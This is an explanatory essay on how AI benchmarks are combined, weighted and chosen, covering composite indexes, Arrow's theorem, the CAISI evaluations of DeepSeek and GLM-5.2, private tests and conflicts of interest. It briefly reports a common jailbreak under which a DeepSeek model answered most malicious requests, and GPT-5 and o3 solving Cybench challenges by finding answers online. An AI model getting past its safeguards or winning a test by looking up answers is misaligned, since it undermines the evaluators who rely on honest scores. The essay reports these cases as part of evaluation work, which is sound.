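An assessor with two privacy benchmarks that can't replace each other could run both and combine the results into a composite score, a single number that is usually a weighted average. A composite score reduces the effect of one inaccurate benchmark. If one of four equally weighted benchmarks is off by 12 points on the gap between two models and the other three are accurate, the average is off by only 3. A composite score can also cover more of what the assessor wants to measure. For example, one privacy benchmark might test whether a model reveals people's home addresses, while another tests whether an agent leaks the files it is working on.

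The protection is weaker when the benchmarks make similar mistakes. If each of $k$ benchmarks has an error with standard deviation $s$, and every pair of errors has the correlation $r$, the error of their average has the standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}$$

If each benchmark's error has standard deviation $s$, the average of four benchmarks with independent errors has an error with standard deviation half of $s$. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the figure is 79% of $s$, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind cannot bring it below 71%. Three of the five safety benchmarks in the privacy case share a judge model, so averaging them would leave most of that judge's mistakes in place.

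### Members and weights

Suppose model A scores 90 on one benchmark and 60 on another, while model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, A wins by 75 to 72.5. With weights of 40% and 60%, B wins by 73 to 72. B leads whenever the first benchmark has less than about 43% of the weight. An assessor who combines benchmarks still has to choose which ones to include and how to weight them, and either choice can change which model ranks first.

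Equal weights aren't neutral, because a benchmark on which scores vary widely has more influence on an average. Suppose model A leads model B by 20 points on one benchmark and trails by 15 on another, so A has the higher average with equal weights. If scores across many models have a standard deviation of 20 points on the first benchmark and 5 on the second, A's lead is one standard deviation and B's is three. B then wins with equal weights if the assessor divides each score by its benchmark's standard deviation before averaging.

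An average also lets good results offset bad ones. A model with unsafe rates of 2%, 2% and 50% on three benchmarks averages 18%, which is within a 20% limit. Applying the limit to each benchmark separately usually makes more sense for a threshold claim about safety.

If model B does better than model A on every benchmark in the set, B ranks higher whatever positive weights are used. This is worth checking before arguing about weights.

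### Benchmarks as voters

The assessor could combine the models' rankings instead of their scores, which avoids the problem of different scales. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the models are candidates and each task's ranking is a vote. Several well-known benchmarks work this way, including HELM, which ranks models by how often each one beats another on a task.

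Voting has a well-known limit, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950. As Zhang and Hardt apply his theorem, if there are at least three models and three tasks, and the tasks can rank the models in any order, no rule for combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task always decides the overall ranking.
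- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Win rates fail the third condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called P, Q and R, and then add a fourth model, S:

| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking with S added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

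With three models, P and Q each win 10 comparisons and R wins 7, so P and Q tie. Adding a fourth model, S, puts Q ahead of P by 19 wins to 16, although P and Q keep the same order on every task. (The paper gives 17 for P, a slip that doesn't affect the result.) With only P and Q, P wins on six of the nine tasks. An assessor could therefore report a win for P, a tie or a win for Q, depending on which other models are included.

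Comparing the models two at a time doesn't produce a ranking here either, because P beats Q on six tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when an assessor compares only two models. Counting the tasks each model wins is then a consistent rule, though it treats a 1-point lead the same as a 30-point lead.

### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, since adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages, but averages can be unstable in another way. Random labels shrink the gaps between models on a single benchmark without changing their order, which is part of Hardt's case for trusting rankings. They can still change the order in a composite. In the example where model A scores 90 and 60 and model B scores 70 and 75, suppose 40% of the first benchmark's labels become random. A's lead there shrinks from 20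 points to 12 while B's lead on the second benchmark stays at 15, so B now has the higher average, even though each benchmark still ranks the models as before.

Random labels have the same effect on the ranking as a lower weight. Zhang and Hardt used this kind of change to measure sensitivity, the largest change in a ranking that they could produce by adding different amounts of label noise to different tasks. They measured diversity by how much the tasks disagreed, from 0 if all of them ranked the models identically to 1 if the rankings were unrelated. Three of the seven score-averaging benchmarks they tested show the range:

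| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move by one model, as a share of the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs. For eleven benchmarks that combine rankings, Zhang and Hardt instead added weaker models and checked whether the order of the top fifth changed. The correlation there was 0.61, and they suggest that missing scores may have lowered it.

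Some link between the two measures is unavoidable, because if every task ranks the models the same way, no weights can change the order. The figures in the table are also worst cases, because they allow one task to have at least 100 times the weight of another, which no assessor would propose. With a more realistic limit of a factor of two, Zhang and Hardt could still reverse 13% of the pairs of models on OpenLLM, a leaderboard that averages six varied tasks, and move one of its 100 models about 45 places.

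Combining near-identical benchmarks is a poor way to get a stable result. The composite is stable because it hardly differs from a single benchmark, and it lacks the wider coverage that was a reason for combining benchmarks. When varied benchmarks disagree about models A and B, reporting which weights favour which model is more informative than looking for a set of benchmarks that agree.

### The physical-AI audit

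When a combined score includes several benchmarks of one ability, that ability gets extra weight, even if each benchmark counts equally. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, measured this effect for physical AI, which includes models that help robots understand their surroundings. They collected the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks from published reports and 159 results of their own.

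Two pairs of benchmarks ranked the models almost alike. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which ask questions about pictures, had a rank correlation of 0.88. RefSpatial-Bench and Where2Place, which ask a model to point to a place in a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.86. When the researchers merged each pair into one column and recalculated the averages, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places. MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine places, and GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine.

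Navasardyan and Davtyan then looked for a smaller set. They gave each candidate benchmark $b$ a utility that depends on the set $S$ already chosen:

$$U(b \mid S) = g(b)\,\bigl(1 - R^2(b \sim S)\bigr)$$

Here $g$ is the Gini coefficient, the average difference between two models' scores divided by twice the mean score. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $b$'s scores that a regression on the already chosen benchmarks accounts for. The product is low if a benchmark barely separates the models or if the chosen set already predicts its scores. At each step the researchers added the benchmark with the highest utility and recalculated the utility of the rest.

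| Step | Benchmark | $g$ | $R^2$ | Utility | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | RefSpatial-Bench | 0.343 | 0 | 0.343 | 38.8% |
| 2 | MindCube | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.140 | 54.6% |
| 3 | VSI-Bench | 0.153 | 0.254 | 0.114 | 67.5% |
| 4 | BLINK | 0.106 | 0.087 | 0.097 | 78.5% |
| 5 | Where2Place | 0.265 | 0.783 | 0.058 | 85.0% |
| 12 | CV-Bench | 0.039 | 0.895 | 0.004 | 100% |

The utilities of all 12 benchmarks add up to 0.884, and the first four contribute 0.694 of that, or 78.5%. RefSpatial-Bench contributes almost half of that 0.694 because it has the highest $g$ and is chosen first, so no earlier benchmark discounts its utility. Where2Place has the second-highest $g$ but is chosen fifth because the first four benchmarks already predict 78% of its variation.

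The 78.5% is a share of this utility, so it doesn't mean that the four benchmarks reproduce 78.5% of what the 12 show about the models. Like discriminability in *Benchmark²*, the Gini coefficient divides by the average score and so favours hard tests. In points, Where2Place spreads the models slightly more than RefSpatial-Bench, with a standard deviation of 19.8 against 18.1. If the researchers had used error rates instead of scores, the SAT benchmark would have been the first choice, with a $g$ of about 0.21 against about 0.15 for RefSpatial-Bench. They acknowledge that they didn't try another measure of spread.

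The share is probably also too high, because the late regressions use up to 11 benchmarks to predict the scores of only 27 models and so can fit a lot of noise. In a separate test that predicted each model's score from a fit to the other models, the $R^2$ for CV-Bench was 0.614 instead of 0.895. The benchmarks outside the four therefore add more than the table suggests.

### Similar rankings, different content

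Two benchmarks are statistically redundant if, among the models tested so far, scores on one predict scores on the other. Their tasks may still be quite different. CV-Bench includes counting and judging depth, while EmbSpatial tests whether a model can tell where things are from the viewer's position. A company whose robot counts parcels would want the counting questions, however well EmbSpatial predicts the CV-Bench ranking. The prediction might also fail for the next model, for example if its developer trained it on one kind of task and not the other.

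Benchmarks that test different abilities can look redundant because generally capable models tend to score well on all of them. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated general capability from nine benchmarks that don't test physical or spatial understanding. Removing its effect cut the average correlation between the 12 benchmarks they were comparing from 0.487 to 0.250. The correlation between EmbSpatial and ERQA, a test of planning and reasoning for robots, fell from 0.73 to 0.20. The correlation between the two pointing benchmarks fell only from 0.86 to 0.80, so they probably measure the same specific ability.

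Averages can also hide differences between systems. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of benchmarks for AI agents, looked for the single pattern that best accounts for differences between 16 systems. That pattern explained 67.1% of the variation in benchmark scores but only 32.0% of the variation in results on individual tasks. Some of the drop occurs because single tasks are noisier than averages, but the systems may also differ in ways that don't show up in the benchmark scores.

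In a safety assessment, a privacy benchmark and a fraud benchmark may rank models similarly because compliant models do badly on both. Dropping the privacy benchmark might leave the ranking unchanged, but the assessor would no longer know how often model A gives out private addresses. Low overlap between benchmarks is also hard to interpret, since noise can make a benchmark's scores hard to predict from the others. BLINK may belong among the four because of what it measures, or its selection may be partly due to measurement error.

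### Generalizability theory

A composite is most useful when the models that do well on its members would also do well on other benchmarks of the same kind. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed for psychological tests, estimates this by dividing the variation in scores into parts. One part comes from real differences between models and another from some benchmarks being harder than others. A third, the interaction, comes from models being good at different benchmarks. In its simplest form, the reliability of a ranking based on the average of $n$ benchmarks is

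$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mb}^2/n}$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models and $\sigma_{mb}^2$ is the variance of the interaction, including noise. The difficulty of the benchmarks drops out because it affects every model equally. If the interaction variance is 12 times the variance between models, four benchmarks give a $G$ of 0.25, and the assessor would need 48 to reach 0.8.

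*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimated $G$ at 0.251 for a composite of four safety benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The study collected 60,112 scored answers from six leading models, which answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds (programs that wrap a model in extra steps).

That interval is consistent with both a composite that can't distinguish between models and one that ranks them very well. Gringras concludes that deployment decisions shouldn't rest on a single safety score. The conclusion is sound, but the result doesn't prove that such composites are unreliable, because six models and four benchmarks are too few, however many answers each model gives. The estimate also depends on which models are tested, and adding one without any safeguards would probably raise it.

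Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks probably explain much of the 15.1%. On the sycophancy benchmark, models answering directly resisted agreeing with the user in only 33.8% of cases, by far the lowest score on any of the four benchmarks. A difference in difficulty would raise or lower every model's score without changing the ranking.

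The small figure for scaffolds is partly a result of averaging. In one scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. In another, called map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers. The changes in safety score, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | Questions | With a critic | With map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
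| BBQ (social bias) | 800 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | 500 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four | 2,617 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The critic seems to make almost no difference overall because its effects on BBQ and TruthfulQA nearly cancel out. The map-reduce result depends heavily on the mix of questions. It is −7.3 when benchmarks are weighted by length and would be −5.2 if they were weighted equally. An assessor who used only the refusal and sycophancy benchmarks would have found +3.5, and could have reported that map-reduce makes models safer.

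Even a figure for one benchmark can combine opposite effects on different models. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy questions fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

Whether all four benchmarks belong in a safety score is also debatable. Gringras included TruthfulQA as a control, expecting that scaffolds wouldn't affect its results. Three quarters of the refusal prompts are safe requests that a model should answer. The composite therefore rewards factual accuracy and willingness to help as well as caution, and an assessor who calls it a safety score should explain this.

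### The Artificial Analysis index

Two public indexes of general capability handle members and weights in very different ways. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a weighted average of nine evaluations, with a quarter of the weight in each of four categories:

| Category | Evaluations and weights in version 5.0.1 |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
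| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

These weights reflect a judgment about what matters. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis raised the share of agent tasks to 34% to emphasise them, and in October it went back to four equal categories. An advantage of a simple average is that anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the index from the nine results using different ones.

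The official percentages don't show all of the weighting. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is based on comparisons between pairs of models. To turn it into a score between 0 and 1, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a lead of 100 Elo points is worth 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that, though the benchmark's official weight would still be 15%. Individual questions also count very differently, with each of the 40 problems in CritPt worth 0.25 index points and each of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond worth 0.01.

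Artificial Analysis quickly replaces the benchmarks in its index. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, and VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below because the new tests were harder. Version 5.0, released in October, gave 40% of the weight to three newly added evaluations and replaced CritPt with a harder version. All nine current evaluations have been added or changed since version 4.0.

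Frequent replacement keeps the index from saturating, but it makes scores from different times hard to compare. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 under version 4.1.1. Comparing that score with another model's under version 5.0.1 would show very little about which model is better. Even a small revision can matter when two models' scores are close, since the August update changed the judge models for three evaluations and slightly raised scores.

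### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI estimates the influence of each benchmark from the data. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives every model a capability $C$ and every benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and predicts a model's score as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability exceeds difficulty. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI fits capability, difficulty and slope together and reports a 90% interval for each model. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

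Nobody sets the weights by hand, but the formula implies them. A benchmark's influence on a model's estimate is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's expected score and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the benchmark. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would count almost seven times as much for a model that scores around 50% on both. A benchmark on which a model scores 95% has only about a fifth of the influence that it would have at 50%. The same benchmark therefore counts for more in one model's estimate than in another's.

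The fit gives more influence to benchmarks that follow the common pattern. That suits a measure of general capability, but a test of an unusual skill may get little influence because it measures something the others don't.

Epoch AI still makes many choices itself. According to *Included benchmarks*, its index uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing earns zero, and it lowers a test's maximum score to account for known faults. For example, about 43% of the questions in the main part of the first FrontierMath test were faulty, so a score of 40% becomes 40/57, or about 70%. This adjustment assumes that models earn no credit on the faulty questions, which was clearly untrue of some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When a model has results under several settings, Epoch AI uses the best one on each benchmark. This is suitable for claims about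 what a model can do at its best, but it favors models that people have tested in more ways.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the aim as a set of diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used benchmarks. The set also includes old tests, such as GSM8K and MMLU, that no longer separate the best models. Including them does no harm because the formula gives them little influence on strong models' scores, and they help place weaker models on the same scale. Epoch AI can therefore add harder benchmarks without starting a new scale, as long as enough models have taken both old and new ones.

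However, the scale can still shift, because new results for other models can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and with it the score of a model that nobody has retested. Epoch AI says these shifts are slight, but even a slight shift could reverse the order of two models with close scores, much as the fourth model did in the voting example.

Some of the older results come from developers' own reports, which may include only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models are in the index, funded the research paper behind it, though Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

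Changing the mix of benchmarks could also reverse the order of two models here. One might lead on the general index but trail on Epoch AI's separate software engineering score. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the software score keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculates the models' capabilities from the software benchmarks alone. A company that wants a coding model has good reason to prefer that score to the general index, as long as the intervals are narrow enough to separate the two models.

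Epoch AI had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks because the general index contained almost none. A high general score is therefore weak evidence about a model's hacking ability, and an assessor evaluating that ability should start with the cybersecurity benchmarks.

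## Who should choose: a common benchmark, the assessor's choice or a new private test

An assessor who relies on a composite index leaves the choice of benchmarks to the people who maintain it. An authority or industry body can also prescribe one benchmark for everyone. Otherwise, assessors can choose for themselves and give their reasons, or build a new test and keep its questions private.

If assessors must all use the same benchmark, their results are comparable, and they can't choose a benchmark because of how a particular model scored on it. If assessors are free to choose, they can match the benchmark to the claim they are assessing, which matters, for example, to a hospital worried about patient records. With a new private test, developers can't have trained their models on the questions because they haven't seen them.

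| | Prescribed benchmark | Assessor's choice | New private test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparability over time | High until someone revises it | Only if the assessor keeps the same set | None at first, as there are no earlier results |
| Resistance to training on the test | Low if the questions are public | Depends on the benchmarks | High until the first use |
| Openness to checking | High if the questions are public | High for public benchmarks | Low until someone publishes the questions |
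| Main conflict of interest | Developers may sit on the body that sets it | The assessor may have a client or mandate to please | The same people may write, run and interpret it |

### AILuminate and the fixed target

MLCommons, an industry consortium, released version 1.0 of its safety benchmark AILuminate in December 2024. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, including privacy. It has about 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps hidden for official tests. In October 2025 the consortium added a draft test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

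Each system gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based mostly on how its rate of unsafe replies compares with that of a set of reference models. "Good" means roughly between half and one and a half times the reference rate. If the reference models fail on 4% of prompts, a system that fails on 2.1% and one that fails on 5.9% both get a Good. A buyer can use the grades to compare systems that different assessors tested, but the grade alone isn't enough to choose between two systems that perform similarly.

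The reference also has to stay the same for grades to remain comparable over time. Suppose MLCommons switched to newer reference models that fail on only 2% of prompts. The upper limit for a Good grade would fall from 6% to 3%, and a system that fails on 4% would drop to Fair without having changed. Keeping the old reference would avoid this, but the grades would become less and less informative about how a system compares with current ones.

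Developers can also prepare for a fixed benchmark, for instance by training on the practice prompts if these closely resemble the hidden ones, and they have little reason to work on hazards outside the 12. If a prescribed benchmark is faulty, every assessor repeats the fault. Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, which was widely used though not prescribed.

Answers to public questions can leak to a model during the test as well as before it. When the US government's testing centre ran Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, NIST found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. AILuminate avoids this by keeping its official prompts secret, so a common benchmark can still be partly secret.

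### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

The same testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), chose its own benchmarks when it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. It ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

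According to the announcement, CAISI did the evaluation because President Trump's AI Action Plan required it to study leading Chinese models. The announcement gives much less explanation of why CAISI used these 19 benchmarks, describing them only as state-of-the-art public tests and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

The choice of benchmark greatly affected the size of the American lead. CAISI later listed scores for eight of the capability benchmarks. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight, but its lead was 33.5 points on Cybench, a hacking test, and only 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. Anthropic's Opus 4 beat V3.1 on five and lost on the science test GPQA and both mathematics tests. The Commerce Secretary's statement that "American AI dominates" fits the hacking results much better than the other results.

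Critics objected to the choice of models as well as tests. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that CAISI hadn't tested DeepSeek V3.2, which came out the same week. Because of that timing, the omission limits how long the conclusion stays current but isn't a sign of bias.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a political "hit piece". Hartford makes models without the usual refusals and has a stake in the debate, but the objections don't depend on that:

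- Outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks. This is true, though the public benchmarks in the set were open to anyone.
- CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is wrong as stated, because OpenAI's gpt-oss is one. But one such model is too few to tell whether weak safeguards are typical of Chinese models or of open ones.
- CAISI tested for Chinese government narratives but not for American bias. The test can therefore support the claim that DeepSeek repeats more of the Chinese government's narratives, but not that it is more biased overall.

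### What later evaluations changed

The centre had made its selection of benchmarks easier to defend by spring 2026, when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) named all nine capability benchmarks, identified two with non-public questions, and said it had committed to the suite in advance. It also compared its results with DeepSeek's own. On DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it was similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

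The scores for V4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models DeepSeek considered comparable, show where that difference comes from:

| Benchmark | Subject | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 (non-public set) | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 79% | 74% |
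| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 72% | 74% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% |

V4 does worst on the two benchmarks with non-public questions, as we would expect if training on public tests had raised its other scores. But it also trails by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public (CAISI estimated V4's score there from a subset of the tasks). V4 may be weaker at hacking, long software tasks and abstract puzzles than at exam questions. *How far behind are open models* analysed 17 benchmarks and found open models 8–10 months behind the best closed ones on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public tests. The two groups of tests may also differ in content, which could explain the larger gap on private tests.

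A dated copy of the benchmark list would make CAISI's advance commitment easier for readers to trust. CAISI did select benchmarks by result in one chart, which shows the benchmarks DeepSeek chose next to only those from CAISI's own suite on which V4 lags.

The weights matter too. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, so the single test of abstract reasoning counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. In a plain average of the nine scores above, Opus 4.6 leads by 4.8 points. Averaging within each subject first raises the lead to 7.7. (CAISI's overall estimate comes from a statistical model of individual tasks, but uses the same equal weights.)

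Committing to one's own benchmark suite doesn't settle disputes with people who use another. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI found a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while the gap stays fairly steady on Artificial Analysis' index. On the podcast Interconnects, Florian Brand says that each side of that argument brings up its favourite benchmarks, and admits that he does too.

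CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) labels each benchmark as public or private and quotes the developer's claims beside its own results. CAISI now uses older benchmarks such as Cybench only to estimate trends. The set still includes SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had abandoned, and three mathematics tests on which all five listed models scored at least 95%. Those tests keep the results comparable with those of earlier assessments but do little to distinguish the models.

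Scores were not fully comparable even within the series. CAISI enlarged its censorship test between the first two evaluations, so it warned readers not to compare the scores directly. In July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws. Fifteen days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for the same model. Because of how Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was hosted, the two institutes could run only some of their tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone, and so reported a wider margin of error.

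### NIST's private tests and DualChem

NIST is also building a standing service for private tests, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it set out in a road map on 24 July (NIST, 2026). An organisation can supply an unpublished dataset and a task for models to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, NIST runs them in a closed environment, and a public leaderboard shows the scores with their uncertainty.

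The programme started with three tests and results from a single model, so it couldn't yet compare models. According to NIST's *FAQs*, its first subjects are quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in video. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, and warns against expecting results on the current few to carry over to new data and tasks. An assessor couldn't use the programme to answer a privacy question today unless someone supplied a privacy dataset. Participation is voluntary, so developers who expect a poor result can decline to take part.

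Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, released DualChem in October 2026 as a private test for one risk. It developed the test with CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, with the best at roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

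With 600 questions, a score of 67% has a standard error of 1.9 points, so two leading models would need to differ by about 5 points before an assessor could confidently rank them. It is also unclear whether a higher score is better, because a more accurate model is more useful to both honest and dangerous chemists. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study "uplift", the help a novice gets beyond what they already know. Accuracy on written questions is only indirect evidence of uplift, and measuring it directly would require comparing novices with and without the model.

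Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that holding the questions back was key to trusting the results. Secrecy does make it much harder to train on the questions. But Akhtar and colleagues pointed out that a private test can still saturate, and testing a closed model over the internet sends every question to a server that someone else controls. CAISI ran the DeepSeek and Z.ai models on its own servers but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. If those services kept the PortBench tasks and the developers trained on them, the next American models would have an advantage over the Chinese ones. Outsiders can't check whether this happened, though nothing suggests that it did, and contracts may well forbid it.

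### Checking a test that outsiders can't see

Outsiders can at least check that nobody changed a hidden test. Before testing begins, the assessor runs the file of questions and scoring rules through a hash function, which produces a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. The assessor publishes the code straight away and the file later. Anyone can then recompute the code and see whether it matches.

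The assessor can also reveal a few questions while the rest stay secret, if each question has its own code. A public source of random numbers should pick them, so that the assessor can't choose the most presentable ones. If someone altered 10% of the questions, a random sample of 30 would include at least one altered question with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

A matching code doesn't show that the questions are good, or that the assessor didn't give a copy to one developer. To judge quality, someone independent has to read the questions, either in confidence or after publication. CAISI reproduces developers' published scores on public tests such as GPQA Diamond. This is good evidence that it set the model up correctly, but not that PortBench is a fair test of software engineering.

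### Supervised tests with new questions

Wohnig and colleagues want AI testing to work more like a supervised school exam, with secret questions, identical conditions and regular replacement of the questions. Their prototype, PeerBench, divides the work among many people:

1. A contributor writes a test and its scorer, and fixes both with a hash.
2. The registered models take the test, and the contributor records the answers and scores.
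3. At least three randomly assigned reviewers grade the test's quality from −1 to 2.
4. The platform calculates how much the test counts towards each model's overall score.
5. As new tests arrive, the platform retires those with no weight, or else the oldest, and publishes them with the models' answers.

If $q$ is the average quality grade and $\rho$ is the contributor's reputation score, the weight of a test is

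$$\max\{0,\ 0.7q + 0.3\min(2,\ \rho/100)\}$$

A test with a quality grade of 0 gets a weight of 0.6 if its contributor has a reputation of 200, while a test with a grade of 0.5 gets only 0.35 if it comes from a newcomer with no reputation. Wohnig and colleagues present the formula as one possible version, and a smaller bonus for reputation would reduce the problem. The reviewers' incentives look harder to fix. Their reputation depends on agreeing with the final consensus, and they can see each other's grades, so copying earlier reviewers is safer than reporting a fault that the others missed.

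Replacing questions makes scores harder to compare over time. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that the fairest comparison would test all models at once, on questions written before any of the models came out, and then discard the questions. Models tested in different rounds would then have no questions in common. Even if only a fifth of the questions are replaced each month, oldest first, two models tested five months apart share none. An assessor could rerun the older model on the new questions if its developer still offers it. PeerBench mostly tests models on request rather than all at once, which is quicker but gives later models questions that may already have leaked.

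Wohnig and colleagues also answer several objections:

- Researchers need open questions to find out why a model fails. Retired questions would serve as practice material.
- Secret questions may favour one kind of model. A board with members from several institutions would oversee them, publish statistics on their content and release them after use.
- The system would be expensive. A neutral body such as NIST or MLCommons could host it, paid for by submission fees and public money.
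- Slower results may slow down research. They accept this as the price of more reliable scores.

The reply about secrecy is only partly convincing, because a company choosing a model this month can't wait until the questions are retired and published. Publishing them later does give the testers a reason to be careful, and it lets others correct errors in the results.

### Conflicts of interest in building a test

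In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues describe four ways to organise test development. A government institute can build tests itself, build them jointly with contractors, fund others to build them, or leave the work to AI companies. Companies have much of the expertise and the best access to their models, but they profit from favourable results. Outside firms that need repeat business from those companies have a weaker version of the same incentive. Government institutes are independent of the companies and can use classified information, which is valuable for tests about weapons, but they may lack specialists.

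A government institute can be independent of AI companies and still favour its own country. A NIST presentation (2026) lists shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI" among CAISI's focus areas. Yet some of CAISI's published findings don't serve that aim. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that publicly known attacks never succeeded in hijacking GLM-5.2. Those results make deliberate distortion less likely, but a mandate can still influence what an institute chooses to test, such as whose propaganda it looks for.

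Using a benchmark that someone else wrote can also introduce a conflict of interest. CAISI used FrontierScience, which OpenAI developed, to compare OpenAI's models with their competitors. The scores show no obvious sign of favouritism, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview came first with 83% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 79%. An assessor can check any developer's benchmark for favouritism by seeing whether that developer's models do unusually well on it compared with similar tests.

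For DualChem, the government chose the subject, so Scale did not choose which risk to examine. Scale supplied the testing expertise and evaluated the models, and Fenkell said that the government should interpret the results and decide policy. But Meta, which makes models that such a test could cover, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so it would be better for someone else to run the test on Meta's models. The auditors that developers are hiring under the White House accord have a similar conflict of interest, because their next contract may depend on the company they are judging. The assessor in the privacy case is better placed, because the client is buying a model and has no obvious reason to prefer A or B.

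## What a written justification should contain

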